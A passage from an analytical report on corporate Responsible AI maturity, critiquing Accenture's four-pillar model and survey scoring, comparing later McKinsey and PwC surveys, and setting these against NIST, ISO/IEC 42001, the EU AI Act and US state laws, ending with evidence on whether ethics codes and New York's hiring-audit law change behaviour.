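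The table is a reconstruction, because Accenture did not publish the stages in terms of the 2021 pillars. It puts each item in Accenture's description under the pillar it fits best. "Inferred" marks cells for which the description has little or no information.

| Pillar | Principles | Programme | Practice | Pioneer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Training varies by project; few named roles (inferred) | An operating model assigns the work | A training academy for employees | Dedicated staff look for future risks |
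| Operational | Occasional risk reviews; no set process for model risk | A method for assessing risk and a design for monitoring, both new | Risk assessments, regular audits and continuous monitoring across the company | Procedures change as technology and law change |
| Technical | Each team chooses its own tests (inferred) | Records of training data, inputs and outputs; few tools | Standard tests for bias, accuracy and explainability; filters for personal data | Red teaming and new test methods; real-time checks on data |
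| Reputational | Written principles, perhaps unpublished | Plans for a public statement (inferred from a client's case) | Public claims that audits can support (inferred) | A name as a leader; open work with regulators and affected communities |

The reputational row needed the most guesswork. Accenture's practice stage mentions meeting legal obligations but nothing about what the company tells customers.

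Accenture illustrates each of the first three stages with one company, and uses itself as the example of the practice stage. Its example of the principles stage is an unnamed Asian manufacturer that halved the time its staff needed for an AI ethics checklist. Luthra, Randhawa and colleagues (2025) describe what seems to be the same case in Accenture's later Asia-Pacific report, *Leapfrog with responsible AI*. In their account, Konica Minolta, a printing and imaging company, only expects to halve the time.

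### The five levels and how the scores work

Reuel and colleagues call their five levels initial, assessing, determined, managed and optimised. A company gets two scores from 0 to 100, each with its own level.

The organisational maturity score averages a company's scores on components such as governance, monitoring and training. Each component has five possible answers, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. For training, a company scores 0 if it offers no official Responsible AI course and 25 if individual projects arrange their own. General guidance for people with Responsible AI duties is worth 50, a one-off course designed for each role is worth 75, and continuing courses for each role are worth 100. The paper gives the number of components as eight but lists a ninth, procurement, without defining its levels.

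For the operational maturity score, the executive first selects which of 13 risks are relevant to the company's AI, then answers questions about concrete safeguards against only those risks. A safeguard earns 100 points if the company requires it for all its relevant AI systems and zero otherwise, even if the company is halfway through introducing it. The average is the percentage of relevant safeguards that the company has fully in place.

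The boundaries between the levels are 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 on both scales. They lie halfway between the possible answers, so a company's organisational level is the answer closest to its average. A company with three of eight measures in place scores 37.5, which the published table puts in both level 2 and level 3.

Suppose the bank's chief risk officer fills in the survey and gives these answers about the organisation.

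| Component | The bank's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Roles, reporting and incentives work across the bank | 75 |
| Risk management | The bank is rolling out a framework | 75 |
| Risk identification | The bank is rolling out a structured method | 50 |
| Risk mitigation | Teams use a full set of tests, with stage gates | 75 |
| Monitoring | The bank is rolling out a central plan | 50 |
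| Cybersecurity | There is a response plan for AI incidents | 75 |
| Sponsorship | The chief executive leads the work and meets regulators and peers about it | 100 |
| Training | Some projects arrange their own | 25 |
| Average | | 65.6 |

The bank is at level 4, "managed". The scoring is slightly inconsistent, because a risk management framework that the bank is still rolling out gets 75 points, while a monitoring plan at the same stage gets 50.

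Next, the risk officer names four risks as relevant: reliability, transparency, discrimination and environmental damage. The survey lists six measures for reliability, four for transparency and five for each of the other two, so the bank answers questions about 20 measures. It has seven fully in place and scores 35, which puts it at level 2, "assessing". It gets no points for comparing results across customer groups, because it does this for the loan model but not its credit card model.

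A year later the bank fills in the survey again, without having added any safeguards. This time the risk officer leaves out discrimination and environmental damage as risks. Those two risks have ten measures between them, and the bank has only one in place. With those measures no longer counted, the bank has six of the remaining ten in place and scores 60, which moves it up a level to level 3.

The risk officer might do this without intending to cheat, because people may well find it easier to call a risk relevant when their company has already done something about it. The companies in the survey named 4.4 of the 13 risks on average, and each additional risk was associated with an operational score 0.65 points lower. Reuel and colleagues suggest that more risks are harder to manage, which is plausible, but the scoring rule could produce the same pattern. A company that wants to track its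 own progress should fix its list of risks in advance and have someone outside its model-building teams choose it.

The operational score also gives every measure the same weight, so a basic security measure such as multi-factor login counts as much as an independent audit of the company's models. Reuel and colleagues chose equal weights because a measure's importance depends on the context, and any set of weights would have been hard to defend. This is reasonable for comparing a thousand companies, but it makes the score a poor guide to what one company should do next, because the bank would gain as many points from a carbon statement as from testing all its models for bias.

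Neither score covers the reputational pillar. The survey has no measures for brand damage, so naming that risk does not affect either score. The bank could also publish a false account of its fairness tests and keep both scores.

The scores don't cover principles either, even though Accenture named its first stage "setting responsible AI principles". On the organisational side, 97% of companies had passed that stage. But Accenture reports that 70% had company-wide principles, while Reuel and colleagues give 55% for principles and 70% for guidelines. Even if 70% had principles, at least 27% of companies had passed the first stage without reporting any principles. Some of them may have had policies that served the same purpose.

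### What the 2024 survey found

In February and March 2024, the survey covered 1,000 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. An outside firm recruited them through LinkedIn and other channels, paid them to take part, and removed anyone who finished suspiciously fast or gave the same answer throughout. The survey excluded companies that didn't use AI, executives who had no view of Responsible AI decisions, and companies that neither named a risk nor expected regulation. Accenture helped fund the study and collect the data, and four of the paper's seven authors worked there.

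The table gives the share of companies at each level. The figures imply that Accenture merged the two lowest levels into its principles stage.

| Level and score | Accenture's stage | Organisational | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, initial (0 to 12.5) | Principles | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| 2, assessing (12.5 to 37.5) | Principles | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| 3, determined (37.5 to 62.5) | Programme | 25.0% | 40.6% |
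| 4, managed (62.5 to 87.5) | Practice | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| 5, optimised (87.5 to 100) | Pioneer | 8.9% | 0.8% |

About 9% of companies reached the top organisational level and 0.8%, only eight companies, reached the top operational level. No company reached both, a result Accenture emphasises. But if the two scores were independent, the chance that none of those eight would also be among the 9% would be nearly one in two.

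Accenture's overall index averages the two scores with a third for generative AI. On this index, 78% of companies are at the programme stage. Because the index is an average, good paperwork can make up for missing safeguards. If the bank scored 40 for generative AI, its overall score would be (65.6 + 35 + 40) ÷ 3, or 46.9. It would count as having established a Responsible AI programme even though 13 of its 20 relevant safeguards are not fully in place.

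### Is the gap real?

The average company scored about 70 on the organisational side and about 35 on the operational side. Reuel and colleagues see this difference as a gap between planning and execution. Some of it comes from the scoring rules, because unfinished work earns points only on the organisational side.

The paper shows the full range of answers for two groups of measures, one protecting data quality and the other covering "human interaction" risks such as misuse and overreliance. In both groups, the average measure was fully in place at about 45% of the companies that answered, and about another third were rolling it out. Under the published rule, each group would score about 45 points. If companies also got 75 points for rolling a measure out, 50 for using it occasionally and 25 for considering it, each group would score about 79, which is higher than the average organisational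 score.

The gap would not necessarily disappear for every risk. The paper's charts for reliability, accountability and several other risks show lower shares of finished measures and leave out the unfinished ones. Reuel and colleagues also call human interaction the least developed operational area, which is hard to reconcile with their chart. There is also a good argument for the strict rule, since a monitor that the train company is still building won't catch a wrong refund answer. Still, it is safer to conclude from the data that most companies have started but few have finished than that companies plan without acting.

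Executives may also have expected others to do part of the work. In the survey, 88% thought the developers of large general-purpose models, rather than the companies using them, would be responsible for reducing the associated risks. A company that believes this has less reason to build its own safeguards. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot, but the argument was rejected.

### Regulated companies probably score higher

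Reuel and colleagues report a negative correlation between exposure to AI regulation and both scores. They take this as a sign that regulation and risk complicate the work, but their own tables indicate the opposite.

The survey asked whether the company expected to come under AI regulation. The answers, in order, were "already", "within 3 years", "within 5 years", "no" and "unsure". If the researchers numbered them from 1 to 5, a high number means little exposure to regulation, and a negative coefficient means companies with less exposure score lower.

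On this numbering, the answers average 2.3. With the numbers reversed, they would average 3.7. Each regression also implies an average, because its line passes through the mean of the data, and both give 2.3 to 2.4. Companies already under AI regulation therefore probably scored six or seven points higher than companies that expected none. This is an inference from the tables, not a correction that Reuel and colleagues have issued.

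Even then, regulation may not be the cause. Regulators tend to start with industries such as banking, where companies had risk departments long before they adopted AI.

Comparisons between industries and countries are even weaker evidence. Accenture found no significant differences in maturity across industries, but it still ranks them, with high-tech and software companies near the top. The 19 industries average about 53 companies each, so the margin of error on a percentage for any one industry can reach 13 percentage points.

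### How far to trust the answers

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their data. They left out smaller companies, and those that took part may not represent the rest. Executives who care about responsible AI are more likely to answer. People also tend to describe their employers favourably, which the survey's anonymity should have reduced but can't have eliminated. Respondents from different cultures may use the rating scales differently, and some questions had no "not applicable" option.

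The answers about senior leadership suggest that some bias remained. When the survey asked how far the chief executive or board supported Responsible AI, none of the 1,000 executives chose "no active/explicit involvement", and about 79% answered that their leaders took full responsibility for it. Some respondents were chief executives or board members rating themselves.

Accenture also reports rapid progress since 2022. The share of companies with a fully working governance model rose from 31% to 76%, and the share with a fully working risk framework rose from 48% to 69%. These figures are again based on executives' descriptions of their own companies. Governance may have improved a great deal in those two years, but executives may also have learned which answers make their companies look good.

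The survey works best as a baseline for early 2024. Companies then worried mostly about chatbots and generated text, and Accenture's report still describes AI agents as something cautious companies hesitate to use. Luthra and colleagues' Asia-Pacific report came out in 2025, but its maturity figures come from the same survey, so they don't show later progress.

That report says 12% of Asia-Pacific companies were organisational pioneers, against 8% elsewhere. Only about 220 of the 1,000 companies were from Asia, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. The report also treats operational weakness as a regional problem, with causes such as fragmented regulation and poor data systems, because 90% of Asia-Pacific companies were in the two lowest operational stages. But the figure for the whole sample was 93%, so companies in the region did slightly better than average.

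### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of change since 2024 comes from two surveys by McKinsey, a consultancy that, like Accenture, advises companies on AI. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) helped to run the surveys and reports the results in its *AI Index Report 2026*. McKinsey scores companies on four levels. A company at level 1 has developed basic practices, at level 2 is building them into the organisation, at level 3 has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 runs a comprehensive programme that anticipates problems.

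The first survey, in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and found an average maturity score of 2.0. The second, in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, covered about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 and found an average of 2.3. At these scores, the average company was still building its practices into the organisation.

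The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The second sample was smaller, and McKinsey added a fifth part to the score for controls on AI agents. Companies did poorly on that part, so the rise on the original four may have been larger than 0.3. Some of the earlier figures are also inconsistent. McKinsey first gave the United States a score of 2.4, while Stanford HAI's later comparison gives North America 2.1 for the same survey. Most of the North American respondents were presumably from the United States, so the two scores should be closer.

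One of the clearer changes is that fewer companies lack Responsible AI policies. Stanford HAI reports that the share without any fell from 24% to 11%. The share with no business function responsible for AI governance also fell, from 9% to 5%, and the share that gave the job mainly to a dedicated AI governance role rose from 14% to 17%. In the second survey, companies with a specialist AI governance role or an internal audit or ethics team in charge averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with nobody clearly in charge. This doesn't prove that appointing someone helps, since companies that take the work seriously would probably appoint someone anyway.

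Accenture found fully working governance at 76% of companies in early 2024, but almost two years later McKinsey found only about 30% at level 3 or above for governance, with similar shares for strategy and control of agents. Governance is unlikely to have collapsed in between. The samples differed, and it is easier for a company to agree that its governance model works than to reach a level that requires every necessary practice. Any single percentage for "companies with mature AI governance" therefore depends mostly on how the question was worded.

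The two consultancies' surveys also differ on skills. In Accenture's, around 80% of companies thought they had enough people with skills in AI governance, regulation, technical risk and security. In McKinsey's, the share naming gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle rose from 51% to 59%. Perhaps companies discovered how much they didn't know once they began the work. Executives may also find it easier to admit to an "obstacle" than to having too few skilled staff.

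The average score rose, but companies paid less attention to fairness. The share that considered equity and fairness a relevant risk fell from 34% to 30%, and the share working to reduce that risk fell from 29% to 22%. Meanwhile, the share working to reduce inaccurate output rose from 55% to 71%. A company that stopped naming discrimination as a risk could even have gained points on Accenture's operational score.

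Agents are another weak point. In the second survey, 44% of companies considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, and 29% were doing something about it. The train company, for example, might know that its chatbot could pay out a wrong refund but not have set a £50 limit on refunds.

Among companies that had had an AI incident, the share rating their own response as excellent also fell, from 28% to 18%. Only about 8% of companies reported any incident, roughly 40 in the second survey, so the fall could be partly chance. It could even be a good sign if companies had become more honest or raised their standards.

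Accenture and McKinsey both find that companies spending more on Responsible AI score higher. In Accenture's findings, companies that put more than 10% of their AI budget into it were twice as likely to be in the top two operational stages. McKinsey's high spenders invested at least $25 million. Companies that can spend that much are usually very large and already have lawyers, auditors and security teams, which may partly explain their higher scores.

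The most optimistic recent figures come from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that is paid to advise companies on AI and to check their AI systems. In its survey of 310 American business leaders in September and October 2025, 28% put their companies at the highest of four stages, "strategic", and 33% at the stage below, "embedded". Twenty-one percent said their companies were still developing training and governance structures, and 18% said theirs were working on basic policies.

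PwC found that 78% of companies at the strategic stage rated themselves very effective at setting and communicating Responsible AI priorities, compared with 35% at the training stage. PwC presents this as a sign that maturity brings results, but the same person rated both the company's stage and its effectiveness, and someone who thinks well of the programme will tend to rate it highly on both. PwC reports that 69% of strategic-stage companies had tests for AI agents "in place or planned", a figure that combines companies that test their agents with companies that intend to.

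### What companies publish

*Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and the United Nations agency UNESCO, looks at what companies disclose instead of what their executives say in surveys. The foundation is the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells information and AI software to lawyers and accountants.

The foundation's researchers examined public information from nearly 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, according to Thomson Reuters. They found that 72% conducted no AI impact assessments and that fewer than one in ten assessed effects on ethics or human rights. Only 14% had policies to reduce AI's negative effects on workers. The UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, a summary of the same study, reports that 44% of companies had an AI strategy and one in ten publicly committed to a governance framework. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking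 AI but not governing it* reports that 13% committed to a recognised framework or standard and only 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models.

These figures probably underestimate what companies do. A bank can keep a good inventory and assess every model without publishing anything about either, and its lawyers may prefer not to publish. "Conducts no impact assessments" therefore means "has published no evidence of one". The study also covers a different set of companies from the consultancies' surveys, so the percentages can't simply be subtracted from one another.

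Still, executives have reasons to overstate their companies' work and lawyers have reasons to publish little of it, so the true figures for most practices probably lie in the very wide range between what surveys report and what companies publish. For a register of AI models, the 2.7% is a minimum, and the surveys give no trustworthy maximum. A survey firm could narrow the range by asking 50 randomly chosen respondents to show, in confidence, their AI inventory, their latest fairness test and the record of one release that a reviewer had stopped.

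## How the pillars compare with other frameworks, standards and laws

A company that follows almost any Responsible AI framework will need an AI inventory, fairness tests and records of the releases it stopped. The frameworks group this work differently, and some justify their grouping better than others. Under standards and laws, someone outside the company may also check the work.

### Other ways to divide the work

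Microsoft's model of May 2023 has the best-documented origin. In *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) divide Responsible AI work into 24 dimensions, each with five levels from "latent" to "leading". In 47 interviews, they asked Responsible AI specialists and AI practitioners for examples of more and less mature practice, then drafted the dimensions from the answers. Another 56 experts at Microsoft revised the draft and helped define the levels, mostly in focus groups and further interviews.

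The Microsoft team specialised in user experience (UX) research, and its model reflects that. The 24 dimensions include how colleagues from other disciplines perceive UX staff and how ready UX staff are to work on AI. A team of lawyers would probably have produced a different list. The team had not yet piloted the model when it was published.

The dimensions form a pyramid, with leadership, policy and tools at the bottom, the way teams work together in the middle, and the handling of particular risks at the top. Progress higher up depends on the layers below. This claim could be tested, unlike anything in the four-pillar model, for instance by checking whether teams with good tools but indifferent leaders fail to progress.

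Accenture calculated an overall score in 2024. Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against doing so because the dimensions depend on one another. They also suggest that senior leaders and teams rate the company separately and treat any disagreement as a sign of room for improvement. A survey of executives alone can't reveal disagreement between leaders and teams.

EY's *4 pillars of a responsible AI strategy* comes from another firm that advises companies on AI. Its pillars are a governance structure, the intake and risk rating of new projects, checks during development, and monitoring. The governance structure has three "lines of defence". Technical teams manage the risks of what they build, a second group reviews their work, and independent risk and audit staff check both. EY says its own professionals developed the framework and describes no study that supports dividing it into these four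 pillars.

The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a playbook written with Accenture, has nine "plays", which are actions for a company to take rather than areas of work. The Forum justifies the playbook by stating that fewer than 1% of organisations have fully put responsible AI into practice. That figure may show that companies need advice, but it doesn't show that they need these nine plays in particular.

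The main checks on the train company's refund chatbot would be much the same whichever framework the company used. Under EY's scheme, it would rate the project's risk at intake and monitor the chatbot for invented answers. With Microsoft's, the team would also ask whether designers and customer service staff had joined the project early enough. Under Accenture's organisational pillar, the company would also ask whether an employee who finds a wrong answer can safely report it. EY recommends educating staff but has no separate pillar for training or the freedom to object.

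The headings probably matter most when managers divide a budget, because a task without a heading is easy to leave unfunded. A company with no process at all could start with EY's sequence. A company whose reviewers keep getting overruled would learn more from Microsoft's or Accenture's model.

### The NIST framework

NIST, the American standards agency that Accenture wrote to in 2021, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the loan model, the bank would name the reviewer and give them authority (govern), work out who could be wrongly rejected and how that would harm them (map), run the fairness test (measure), and decide whether to fix, delay or drop the model (manage). Governing continues throughout the other three functions.

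NIST does not set the level of risk a company may accept. A bank can follow the framework whether it tolerates a gap of two points between men and women or a gap of ten. NIST also issues no certificate, so a company that says it "aligns with NIST" may have done anything from running a full programme to holding one meeting about the framework.

NIST added guidance on generative AI in July 2024. According to the online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, the agency had not released a draft of a new version of the framework by April 2026.

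### What an ISO certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. It requires support from top management, a written AI policy, risk assessments, assessments of how AI systems affect people, competent staff, internal audits, and correction of any problems the audits find. An annex lists controls for areas such as data quality, suppliers and how staff report concerns. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

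Unlike the NIST framework, the ISO standard allows for certification. The company hires a certification body, since ISO doesn't certify companies itself. The body's auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and examine a sample of records. Certificates typically last three years, with smaller audits in between.

A certificate means that auditors found the management system met the standard, within a stated scope and at the time of the audit. A particular model could still be unfair, inaccurate or illegal. The bank's certificate might cover its credit card business and leave out the loan model. Even if it covers the loan model, the auditors mainly check that the bank has a sensible process and follows it. If the bank sets its limit at ten points and sends every larger gap to a reviewer, it may well pass. Auditors who sample ten of its 200 models could also miss the worst one.

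The bank chooses and pays the certification body, so the auditors have some reason to be lenient. Still, an auditor who has seen the fairness test provides better evidence than an executive who ticks a box in a survey. Anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope first.

Lawmakers have sometimes rewarded companies for following these documents. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies some legal protection for following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state repealed the law before it took effect, according to Braidwood (2026), who runs the AI company GLACIS.

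### The EU AI Act

In 2023, Vorvoreanu and colleagues wrote that until regulation arrived, the responsibility fell entirely on the organisations building and using AI. The European Union's AI Act has since entered into force, but most of its duties for ordinary companies haven't begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, originally due to start in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the late arrival of technical standards as the main reason. In December 2026 the timetable is as follows:

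- Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain uses of AI and required companies to support their staff's AI literacy.
- Since 2 August 2026, new chatbots have had to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.
- Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring.
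- From 2 August 2028, they will cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The Act binds providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the scope rules in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

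If the bank lends in the EU and builds its own loan model, it is both provider and deployer. As provider, it will have to manage risks, examine its data for bias, document and log the system, make it accurate and secure, run a quality management system, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. As deployer, it will have to assign trained people with the authority to oversee the model. Some deployers, including lenders and public bodies, must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants is usually only a deployer and has far fewer duties.

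Much of the operational and technical pillars will therefore become law for high-risk systems. But the bank will check most of this itself, and nobody outside it has to approve the loan model before customers start applying. According to the amending law, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only stand-alone high-risk use that can currently require an assessment by an outside body. Regulators can inspect the loan model later and impose fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

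Older systems get further relief. If the bank puts its model into service before December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk rules won't apply to it. This gives the bank a reason to launch early and then leave a mediocre model alone. The exemption is temporary for public authorities, whose older high-risk systems must comply by August 2030.

The literacy duty, which belongs to the organisational pillar, has become weaker. Companies used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to "take measures to support" its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty now also falls on the Commission and national governments. Cooley describes this as a shift, but the amended article still binds companies. The bank can probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some of its data scientists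 would fail a practice case with a planted fault.

The amendments also help with fairness tests. The bank may know its applicants' sex but not their ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The amendments now let companies use such data to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems, if this is strictly necessary and no other data will do. Companies must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Outside the high-risk rules, they are allowed but not required to look for bias.

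### US state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules. The closest US equivalent was Colorado's 2024 law, which would have required risk management and impact assessments for high-risk AI. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops those internal duties and focuses on what companies owe the people they make decisions about, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

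The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) covers decisions on lending, jobs, housing, insurance and other important services when an automated system materially influences them. A company must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If someone gets an unfavourable decision, the company must give them a plain description of the system's role within 30 days. They can ask the company to correct false personal data and have a human reconsider the decision.

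The law is more precise about the human reviewer than Accenture's pillars are. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, look at the relevant evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output, and not simply defer to that output. A loan officer who approves whatever the model recommends would not qualify. However, a company only has to provide the review where this is "commercially reasonable", and people could dispute whether that covers small loans.

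Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and for now a court order prevents that. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement in April under which xAI will seek an injunction after the state adopts its final rules. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general won't enforce either version of the law until the court rules on that request. As worded, the order covers violations up to 14 days after the ruling, so companies may never face enforcement for breaches in the law's first weeks or months.

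The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed its first draft rules in August. A revised draft in October kept the January start date, according to a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber objected that this promise doesn't bind the office, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties.

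California has kept more of the requirements for internal work. The state's privacy agency (CPPA) announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) that businesses whose data processing falls under the rules must begin risk assessments in January 2026. By April 2028 they must send the agency a summary and attest that they completed the assessments. Rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's.

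California and Colorado regulate different automated decisions. Suppose the retailer's software ranks job applicants, and a manager who understands the ranking reads every application and can overturn it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules on automated decisions cover only systems that substantially replace human judgement, so they don't cover this ranking. Colorado's law applies if the ranking affects who gets the job. It also has no minimum company size, while California exempts businesses below its revenue and data thresholds. Where California's rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it.

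Other states have narrower duties. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have had to disclose in official layoff notices whether AI played a part (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law bind large developers of the most advanced models, so they don't apply to a bank or a train company that only uses AI. A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

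### Pillar tasks that are now legal duties

The table matches each pillar with its nearest counterparts. "High-risk" refers to the EU's categories, and the dates given for high-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring and lending.

| Pillar | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 | Legal duty, and for whom | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | NIST: govern. ISO: leadership, competence, reporting of concerns | EU: all providers and deployers support staff literacy (now); deployers of high-risk systems assign competent overseers (December 2027) | Regulators can investigate; ISO auditors sample records if the company seeks a certificate |
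| Operational | NIST: govern, map and manage. ISO: risk and impact assessments, internal audit, correction | EU: high-risk providers run quality management and monitoring (December 2027). California: covered businesses assess risks (now) | California receives an attestation and summary; EU regulators can inspect |
| Technical | NIST: measure. ISO: controls on data and system development | EU: high-risk providers meet requirements on data, accuracy and security (December 2027) | Before release, an outside body may have to assess biometric systems and some regulated products; the loan model needs no such assessment |
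| Reputational | NIST: parts of govern and manage. ISO: AI policy, information for users | EU: new chatbots identify themselves (now). Colorado and California: covered companies notify people about automated decisions (January 2027) | Customers can see a notice; regulators and courts can act on false statements |

The match is loosest for the reputational pillar. A company has to tell people certain facts, but none of these laws requires it to have a mission or to connect its AI to its values.

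### What the pillars and the laws leave out

The four pillars describe what a company should do but give no rights to the people its decisions affect. Under Accenture's definitions, a bank could build a careful process without telling a rejected applicant that a model was involved. Accenture writes that companies at the highest maturity stage work with affected communities, but not that those communities can demand an explanation. Under Colorado's law, by contrast, the applicant can make the bank reconsider the case even if the model passed every internal test.

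Accenture's independent reviewer only has to be independent of the team that built the system, so the reviewer can still work for the same company and depend on it for promotion. Laws only partly address this problem, since both the EU and California rely heavily on companies to assess themselves. New York City's requirement for an independent bias audit of some hiring tools is an exception.

The pillars also have no penalties. If the bank ignores its two-point rule, its own executives decide what happens, and they may be the people who wanted the launch. They can also change the limits they set, whereas a company can't exempt itself from the EU's list of banned uses.

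In other respects the pillars go further than the law. EU law protects staff who report breaches of the AI Act, but only the company can make it safe for a data scientist to object to a model that is legal and still treats people badly. If the company meets its formal duties, no regulator will ask whether the executive sponsor funded enough reviewers to handle forty open cases.

The pillars also cover systems classed as low-risk by law, which probably include most of what an ordinary company uses. If the train company serves passengers in the EU, the AI Act requires its new chatbot to make clear that it is AI, but doesn't require its refund answers to be correct. A passenger who loses money can complain or sue, as Moffatt did in Canada, but the company decides whether to run the 500 test questions and the nightly comparison with the refund page.

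## Whether such frameworks change what companies do

A company can adopt all four pillars and still build and release its AI exactly as before. To tell whether a framework made a difference, an outsider has to look for changes it caused, such as a delayed launch, a redesigned model, a new fairness test, or a reviewer given a budget and the power to block a release. A new policy or a completed impact assessment shows that the framework made a difference only if it leads to a change of this kind.

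The outsider also needs to know what would have happened anyway. Suppose the bank adopts its two-point rule in January and reviewers send six models back for changes that year. If data scientists had sent back five the year before on their own initiative, the rule may account for only one. A more reliable test would introduce the rule in half of the bank's business units, chosen at random, and compare the two halves a year later.

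No independent study appears to have tested the four-pillar model. Accenture could start by comparing its clients' release records before and after they adopted the model, although companies that hire Responsible AI consultants may already have been planning changes.

Research on Responsible AI relies heavily on what practitioners say about their work. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. The most informative evidence on changes in behaviour comes from outside the four-pillar model: an experiment with a code of ethics, a city law on hiring software, and a set of promises by AI developers.

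### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading it changes what people decide. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

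All the participants then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure". One dilemma was whether to take code home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work to finish it. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an inspection.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the few students who had barely looked at the background page.

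The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, though. With about 50 professionals in each group, a gap has to reach nearly 20 percentage points before chance is unlikely to explain it, and testing 11 dilemmas raises that threshold further. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the same answer, compared with 50% of the others. That gap was probably due to chance, since the corresponding figures for students were 45% and 47%.

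The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to such a statement. It is good evidence that a page of principles in a welcome pack is unlikely to have much effect, but it has little bearing on training, independent review or a safe way to object, because the imaginary company had none of these.

Knowing about a real scandal may matter more than reading a code of ethics. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen case when asked about news stories afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing. McNamara and colleagues did not choose who knew about the scandal, so the difference may arise because students who care about ethics followed the news more closely. A company could test the idea cheaply by teaching half of its data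 scientists about Rotterdam's welfare model and the other half about its own AI principles, then asking both groups to review a practice model with a planted fault.

According to McNamara and colleagues, engineers at Volkswagen had objected to managers about the software but had not gone to the authorities. Lack of knowledge was therefore not the main problem, and a clearer code would probably have told them little they did not already know.

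Earlier research on corporate codes in other fields is mixed. In their short review, McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. These studies used simulated decisions too, which carry no risk to anyone's job or bonus.

Surveys of real workplaces have a different weakness. Researchers can ask employees how much misconduct they have seen, then compare companies with and without training, hotlines or disciplinary rules. But training teaches people to recognise misconduct, so a good programme could increase the amount they report. Employees may also describe their employers favourably, as respondents to the maturity surveys probably did. A correlation between hotlines and less reported misconduct would therefore be weak evidence that hotlines prevent it.

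### New York City's hiring law

Unlike a code of ethics, a law can impose fines. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups, as in the bank's test of approval rates. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

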